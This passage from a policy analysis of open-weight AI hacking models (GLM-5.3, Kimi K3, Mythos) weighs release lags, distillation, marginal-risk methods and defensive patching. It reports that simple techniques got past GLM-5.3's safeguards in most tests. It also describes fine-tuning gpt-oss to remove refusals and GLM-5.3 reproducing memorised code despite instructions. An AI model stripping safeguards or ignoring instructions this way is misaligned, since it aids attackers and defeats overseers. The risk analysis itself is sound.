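Open-weight models also tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its agent skills as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the running cost. CAISI gave the model its own unpublished software test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below even Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of difficult science questions, all of these models scored above 90%.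 Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident.

How far behind Kimi K3 was also depends on the score used. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But the best American models averaged 28.5 steps by then, and on ExploitBench Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, so on those results it could not yet match Mythos Preview.

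### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may partly explain why the lag is so short. The outputs serve as examples of good answers, which saves the developer that is catching up much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. It can collect the outputs through customer accounts, without having the stronger model's weights.

The White House argued in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that foreign models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. A day later, Lebovic (2026) responded in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

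The memorandum's claim would explain GLM-5.2's poor result on CAISI's private software test, but so would tuning for public tests. For hacking, Lebovic's view is easier to believe. A model that only imitates answers will probably stay behind its teacher, but a developer can start with imitation and then improve the model with the kind of practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

If distillation were the main cause of the short lag, developers could lengthen the lag by detecting distillation or keeping their best models private, and the spread of the capability would be less inevitable than it looks. The case of Mythos Preview suggests that these measures would have only a limited effect. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai would have had trouble collecting its exploits. Yet within five months Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits. GLM-5.3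 may still have learned to write code and work as an agent from other hosted models, but how much it learned from them is not publicly known.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. KrASIA adds that a trusted-access programme was to give verified users access to the most sensitive functions.

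According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training could be released with the weights and keep working on other people's computers. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available.

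Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them with almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for exploit work. Two weeks is enough time to fix an obvious mistake in refusal training, but far too little for most software makers to find and repair the flaws such a model could exploit.

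When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it compared the model with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but was far behind at turning them into attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 exploits in a six-hour test, compared with 247. The ability to turn flaws into attacks matters more here. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine them into a complete attack.

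GLM-5.3 was much closer to Mythos Preview than to Mythos 5. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, only about three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. But the two tests were not identical. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai counted everything the model achieved on a task across three revisions, which tends to raise the score. Such choices can matter a lot. Z.ai reported 78% for Mythos 5, while Anthropic's own result for that model, 10.75 of 16 steps, comes to 67%.

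A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit from the model too.

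Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a report that a free rival is unsafe could help it sell Claude. It gains less from reporting that this rival had almost caught up with a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, so that part of the report is more convincing. Other testers' findings partly support it. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's skill at developing exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

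The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. It shows that a beginner who downloads GLM-5.3 will get more help than one who opens a Claude account, but the exact percentage hardly matters for a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals altogether.

GLM-5.3 looked weaker in Irregular's tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. It refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Irregular had first seen similar progress among closed models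 with GPT-5.2, which was eight months older than GLM-5.3. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks.

Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the high scores for finding flaws. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to locate them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, remembering the original code helped the model. Comparing a program with a remembered, correct version is much easier than spotting an error in unfamiliar code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also benefit from remembered code, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

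Lambert reports that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find flaws in Firefox and combine them into a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with that browser. If nobody had yet written a corrected version of the code, the model can't have found the flaws by remembering one. This was one success by capable researchers, and it doesn't show how often the model would do the same for a criminal.

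Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, and further behind the best closed models at carrying out an entire attack. Uren had argued in June that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was still well short of Mythos 5 at building exploits.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

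In early October, Lambert took the apparent quiet after GLM-5.3's release as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. In Lambert's view, security incidents would have increased, but they would have looked like existing trends speeding up rather than a new level of risk.

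Lambert had in mind warnings from Rob Wiblin and Anthropic. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in predicting that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software and that this "would be chaos".

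Critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never really predicted a disaster. Lambert replied that what matters is how people understand a warning, and that the federal government had come to see Mythos as a cyber weapon. Lambert's reply is a fair complaint about the debate, but it doesn't show that the predictions were wrong. Wiblin's statement is specific enough to dispute, while Anthropic's "could be severe" gives no date or amount and would fit almost any outcome.

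Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after the run of serious vulnerability disclosures and a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert gave the theft little weight because that industry has a long history of hacks, and stood by the argument mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. A criminal using the exploit Epoch AI found would have to set up a website and get people with a vulnerable version of Firefox to visit it. Lambert also argued that people are good at finding ways to cope, and that open models help balance attackers and defenders. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during a break-in at the company supports the last point.

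Some of Lambert's evidence could support either side. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. Lambert described this as the system working, but an overloaded system would look much the same at first. Lambert conceded that the chaos had so far mainly affected companies running large digital services, and that this could change.

The bigger problem is that defenders had a head start before GLM-5.3 arrived. By late August, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for more than four months. An attacker with Mythos's weights in April would have faced software that nobody had yet examined with a model of that strength. GLM-5.3's first weeks therefore don't test Wiblin's prediction, which was about Mythos itself getting out. If the head start helped a lot, the quiet after GLM-5.3's release is partly a result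 of restricting access to Mythos, which Lambert considers unnecessary.

Saxe disagrees with Lambert about where to look for harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task, such as finding new flaws, holds back most criminals, but that a private AI agent could help them with many tasks at once. One person could supervise a team of agents breaking into several networks, with no developer watching. On this view, the harm from open weights would be more ordinary break-ins, so a shortage of spectacular new exploits would not be very reassuring. The NCSC's description of the autumn's attacks fits this view better than it fits the warnings about Mythos.

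The NCSC published that description on 24 November, so Lambert couldn't have taken it into account. The description doesn't settle the dispute, because the attackers may have used an older open model. GLM-5.3's main advance was in building exploits, and there is no good public evidence yet that criminals have used it widely for that.

The first three months are evidence against the most extreme prediction, that publishing a model of this strength would cripple essential services within weeks. They are much weaker evidence about slower harm, because criminals need time to build a new model into their work, spies may go unnoticed for a year, and nobody can count what people do with GLM-5.3 on private computers. What happened in those months also doesn't show what the next open models will do. If the lag stays between four and seven months, anyone will be able to download a model as good at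 hacking as the two Astra models some time in the first half of 2027. The Astra models can already break into a hardened network on which every earlier model AISI tried had failed.

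## Whether one developer's decision to release or withhold changes the outcome

Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones. A developer that has trained a model with strong hacking skills can therefore argue that withholding it would lose customers without stopping attackers, because a competitor will soon publish an equally good model that attackers will use instead. If this replaceability argument holds for every developer, the access claim is true, because no single company can keep the capability from malicious users.

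By 2025 several developers had written into their safety policies versions of the argument that a model adds less risk if competitors have already released similar ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published policies considered competitors' models when judging how much risk their own would add. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI had to announce it and stay stricter than the competitor. Anthropic reasoned in its policy that in such a case the extra risk from its own model would be small. These clauses are about safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to publishing weights.

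The argument that withholding a model doesn't change the outcome assumes that a competitor will catch up, that the competitor's timing doesn't depend on what the developer does, that a few months' delay has no benefit, and that attackers switch to the competitor's model as soon as it appears.

Developers take each other's actions into account. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September, but still held that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry takes them. A release can also speed up competitors, because they can use the new model's outputs for distillation and want to win back customers.

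Attackers may not switch models at once either. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model would help them most, and that moving from a hosted model to an open one can be expensive. An attacker may also get more from two models together than from either alone, so a second release could add to the danger even if the new model is no better than the first. The hacker in the OALABS case used models from two companies, though it isn't clear that he needed both.

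### GPT-2 and the competitors who waited

The best-known test of these assumptions is from 2019, when OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that the model could write coherent paragraphs and that OpenAI would not release it because of concerns about "malicious applications". OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, then studied with research partners whether people could use GPT-2 for disinformation, extremist propaganda, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

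By August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. Yet nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face had decided in the spring not to publish the large version of its model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, Grover, and also withheld its largest versions. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model, explaining that it was equivalent in size to the versions of Grover and GPT-2 already public.

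For about six months, several groups had the capability but didn't publish it, at least partly because OpenAI hadn't. This is strong evidence that competitors don't time their releases independently. But by November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give the field a full example of one.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model prevented any harm. When it published the model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no sign that anyone was doing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but this was a demonstration rather than a real case. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

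The August release suggests that the full model wasn't very dangerous. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had published in August. Since the August version was nearly as convincing and had been freely available for more than two months without any known misuse, withholding the full model was probably preventing very little. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the exercise as practice, saying the field would need examples of how to handle riskier research.

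WormGPT, which appeared four years after GPT-2, ran on an open model that was four times the size of GPT-2 and had been published by a different group. The argument that withholding a model makes no difference because someone else will release one was therefore wrong about GPT-2 over several months but right over several years, since criminals eventually got a better model from another developer.

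A staged release also works only if the developer keeps control of the weights. Stability AI tried one in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Measuring what a release adds

To judge whether a release matters, a developer has to compare it with what attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the method that most later work on marginal risk builds on. It has six steps:

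1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is added.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Such studies often showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not test whether a search engine would have helped as much.

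Kapoor and colleagues also assessed one cybersecurity example, the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had used automatic tools to find flaws for many years, there was no known case of criminals successfully using an open model for this, and defenders could use the same models on their own software. But in the same paper, they found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already made these much easier for amateurs to produce.

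The low rating for vulnerability discovery depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The rating dates from February 2024, when the best models still struggled with beginners' security exercises, so it is out of date, but the method still applies. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that malware needs a separate analysis, and that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model because it doesn't compare the risks with the benefits.

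How much a model adds depends largely on the baseline the developer compares it with. GLM-5.3 added a great deal to the tools of 2023 and more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building exploits, but it added nothing compared with Mythos 5. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind, even though a release that adds nothing for an intelligence agency may add a lot for a teenager.

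In November 2026, Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below. For hacking, this comparison can understate the danger. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, but only a few vetted partners could use Mythos 5 without safeguards. For a criminal, the relevant comparison was between GLM-5.3 and the best model already available for download. Z.ai also benefits from a rule that compares its models with stronger closed ones. The framework is stricter in other respects, such as telling developers to test what an attacker could get a model to do after tampering with it.

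### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of that kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch.

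The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss not to refuse requests. For the hacking version, they added training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a web browser. They tested it on professional-level challenges it hadn't been trained on and on five simulated networks. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk.

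The extra training raised scores on the professional challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network without hints. Removing the refusals made no difference to these results because the original model had never refused a security exercise. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent rather than a lack of hacking skill: the model misjudged how long commands would take, or gave up too early on approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching source code in private could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

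The study concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. The researchers thought, however, that the model might slightly increase capability in biology, where it did a little better than other open models on some tests.

This was a much better test than counting how often a model refuses bad requests, because it measured what a determined attacker could do with the weights. But the hacking part compared gpt-oss only with o3, which nobody could download, so it doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to the open models attackers already had. The conclusion about hacking rested mostly on gpt-oss being too weak to do much damage. That reasoning no longer held by July 2026, when Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The finding that extra training barely helps hasn't held for newer models either, since Z.ai made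 large improvements in GLM-5.3 by training an existing base model further.

### How small additions accumulate

In a warning about their own method, Wallace and colleagues said that a series of open releases could gradually bring hacking ability to a high or critical level without any one release being a clear jump. They therefore advised developers to look at total risk as well as marginal risk.

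Small increases in risk from separate releases can add up quickly. Suppose that six developers each publish two open models a year, and that each release raises the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks by 6% over the level just before it. Every developer accepts any increase below 10%, so all 12 releases pass. By the end of the year, the expected harm has doubled (1.06¹² ≈ 2.01). If the developers had measured every release against the level at the start of the year, the second would have failed, because the increase would have reached about 12%. The example assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders reduced the expected harm by a little under 6% between one release and the next, it would stay level.

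*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this practice with that of older safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The same difficulty arises when several developers decide at once. Suppose three developers are each 80% likely, independently, to publish a model of a certain strength this year. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one decides not to publish, the chance falls only to 96%. Each developer can truthfully say that its decision changes the chance by about three percentage points, yet if all three decided not to publish, the chance would be zero. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this kind of reasoning to object that the concept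 of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". The same reasoning is the main argument for joint restraint.

Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who fell ill after working in five asbestos mines, each run by a different company, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable. A developer can therefore bear responsibility for a harm it couldn't have prevented alone.

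One developer's refusal to release a model usually has more effect on when attackers get one than on whether they do. Suppose that three developers each take 12 months on average to publish a model, and that each has the same chance of doing so in each month until it does. The first model then appears after four months on average. If one developer refuses, the first model appears after six months on average, a delay of two months.

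### Whom a delay delays

A two-month delay matters only if it holds back the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem with two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its language model, for example by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The mathematical model also includes the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and defend software.

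The effect of withholding a model depends mainly on how long a group would take to obtain an adequate substitute. Commey treats this time as random, with a constant rate λ for each group, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model has usefulness q to a group, publishing it at once instead of withholding it adds on average q × e^(−λt) to what that group can do at time t.

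Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After one year of withholding, the chance of having a substitute would be 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Publishing immediately would therefore add 39% of the model's usefulness for those attackers and 50% for the defenders.

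The paper's main result is that withholding favours whichever side, sophisticated attackers or defenders, finds substitutes faster. In one of its examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, and publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'.

Commey is careful not to conclude that developers should publish whenever attackers are quicker. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model, and nobody can reverse it afterwards. The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

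| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges of assumptions that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The shares are less informative than the assumptions that changed the ranking. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. The speed at which sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% at the slow end to 12.9% at the fast end. The replaceability argument is mainly about sophisticated attackers,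 who mattered less than opportunistic ones in this model.

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured is the time between release dates, which Commey distinguishes from the time attackers need to find a substitute. An attacker may get a substitute sooner, by stealing the original or buying access from a reseller. They may also get it later, because they still have to obtain a published model and the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI, for example, published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A substitute also has to be good enough for the job, and a model that finds flaws well may still be poor at carrying out a whole intrusion.

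An attacker who has obtained a substitute model still has to build it into their tools and choose victims before attacking. That time affects the comparison between releasing and withholding a model only if the substitute is harder to use than the withheld model would have been, because the attacker would have had to learn to use either one.

Access to a language model doesn't protect defenders until they have installed the fixes. In Commey's model, early access for selected defenders works only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before general release. With the paper's illustrative rates, under which selected defenders take about five months on average, a four-month head start works about 50% of the time and a seven-month one about 63%. If defenders took two years on average and attackers found a substitute in three months on average, a one-year head start would work only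 11% of the time.

Commey had no measurements of how long real attackers or defenders take to find substitutes, and no one else has published any. Commey also warns against treating a developer's own preference as a guide to what is best for society. A company that sells access to its models profits from restricting them whether or not that improves security, and a company that publishes weights can gain users and undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

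### What four or seven months might be worth

A rough calculation can show which of these unknowns matters most. The value of withholding a model is the harm avoided during the delay, plus the later harm avoided through fixes made in that time, minus the defensive work people could have done with the model.

These numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm. Suppose that a competitor will publish an equal model after either four or seven months, and that attackers with such a model would cause 10 extra units of harm a month. Withholding delays 80% of this harm, while the other 20% still occurs because some attackers can get an equal model another way. Selected defenders use the withheld model to fix flaws, but their first fixes take two months to reach users. Each further month of fixing reduces the extra harm by 5% for a year after the competitor's release, which prevents 6 units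 of harm. While the model is withheld, defenders without access lose work worth 6 units a month.

| | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided during the delay | 32 | 56 |
| Later harm avoided through fixes | 12 | 30 |
| Defensive work forgone | −24 | −42 |
| **Value of withholding** | **20** | **44** |
| Value if withholding delays only 10% of the harm | −8 | −5 |

The assumption in the last row reverses the sign of the result. Withholding is worthwhile in this example if it delays more than 30% of the harm with a four-month lag, or more than 17% with a seven-month lag. The threshold is lower for the longer lag because the two months before the first fixes arrive are a smaller share of it. Withholding is still worthwhile without any fixes, though its value falls to 8 units with the four-month lag and 14 with the seven-month lag.

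The result also changes if the competitor's timing depends on the developer's decision. In 2019, several groups waited for OpenAI. If withholding similarly encouraged the competitor to wait two more months, a four-month delay would become six months and its value would rise from 20 to 36.

People who think attackers have little use for the new skills would say that 10 units a month is too high. If the figure were 5, with everything else unchanged, withholding would lose 2 units over four months and gain only 1 over seven. But the value of defensive work depends on the same figure, since fixing flaws that nobody would have exploited prevents no harm. If the value of the defensive work forgone also fell by half, the value of withholding would halve but stay positive.

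The most important unknown is how much of the harm would come from people who couldn't get an equally capable model elsewhere. That share probably depends a lot on how the developer withholds the model. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market, a criminal couldn't buy access from an ordinary reseller or jailbreak a public version. They would have had to steal the weights, misuse a partner's access or train an equal model, and few criminal groups could do any of these. Withholding the model this way probably delayed well over 30% of whatever harm it would have caused through ordinary crime, though the share could be far lower for espionage by a government with its own AI laboratories.

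A developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private delays fewer attackers than one that withholds the model entirely, because some will get past its safeguards or buy a stolen account. If those safeguards are weak, keeping the weights private may delay too little harm to outweigh the drawbacks.

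## What defenders gained from restricted release

The value of delaying attackers' access depends partly on what defenders do in the meantime. If they fix most of the flaws that attackers would have used, the capability can spread without much extra damage, and the harm claim fails. The fullest public record of defenders using such a delay comes from the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

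### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to start first.

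One early find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which a huge number of programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. According to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

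Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its restricted cybersecurity program in early June, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In October it announced a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*). Anthropic thought this was an undercount because only some of the partners had answered its survey. Outsiders can't check the figure, since partners don't publish most of what they find in their own products. "Verified" means that somebody confirmed the flaw, not necessarily that anybody fixed it.

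If Z.ai kept to its plan, it published the weights of GLM-5.3 on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The first partners had a slightly longer head start, because many had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The organisations that joined in June had less than three months.

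### Two ways of choosing the defenders

Anthropic started with a short list of organisations it had picked itself, while OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies on applications. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) describes OpenAI's programme as a two-tier system, in which the company vets researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. By August, approved teams could use a model called GPT-Daybreak-Blue to respond to break-ins, analyse malware and build systems that detect attacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advised companies to get approval before they needed it. This is sensible advice, because Hugging Face had trouble with refusals when it was dealing with a break-in.

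Restricting access to 50 well-known companies lets a developer check each one thoroughly, and a fix by one of them may protect hundreds of millions of users, but everyone else has to wait. Accepting applications for access reaches more defenders but gives criminals more accounts to target.

Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach within six months. Since 6 October, its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, according to The Hacker News. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether flaws are real. Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is reserved for a limited set of organisations, including the existing Glasswing members.

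The tiers differ a lot. Anthropic tried Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench test. Its safeguards blocked all 50 for users outside the programme and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Anthropic says individuals, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply only for Defense Access. That tier is enough for analysing an attack, but probably not for testing whether a system would withstand one.

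### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

When a model reports a flaw, the flaw is still unconfirmed. Someone has to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and users have to install it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software through most of these stages. The May figures for reports and patches below come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). The last row is calculated from the two above it.

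| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled. Another backlog forms before bugs are reported to maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, only 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them. Anthropic says it has confirmed many bugs that it has not yet reported because it lacks the capacity.

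In early September, soon after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the dashboard showed 421 patches for 26,153 suspected flaws. Many of these were surely false alarms or trivial bugs, but most had still not been reported or fixed when the head start ended.

VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives an even worse figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts just 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". The figure is the number of findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts another 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

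*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article, compares VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and traces the gap to different definitions. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 covers only those that the ledger also marks as fixed. The trend differs greatly between the two measures. VulnCheck reports only 15 new fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 from its September figure of 421, which the same VulnCheck researcher had quoted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic's count may contain errors too, because the company relies partly on Claude to spot patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

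VulnCheck also seems to have misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that other people found first while Anthropic was waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Better evidence of the danger VulnCheck had in mind comes from Garrity, who found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people do find the same bugs, and some of those people could be attackers.

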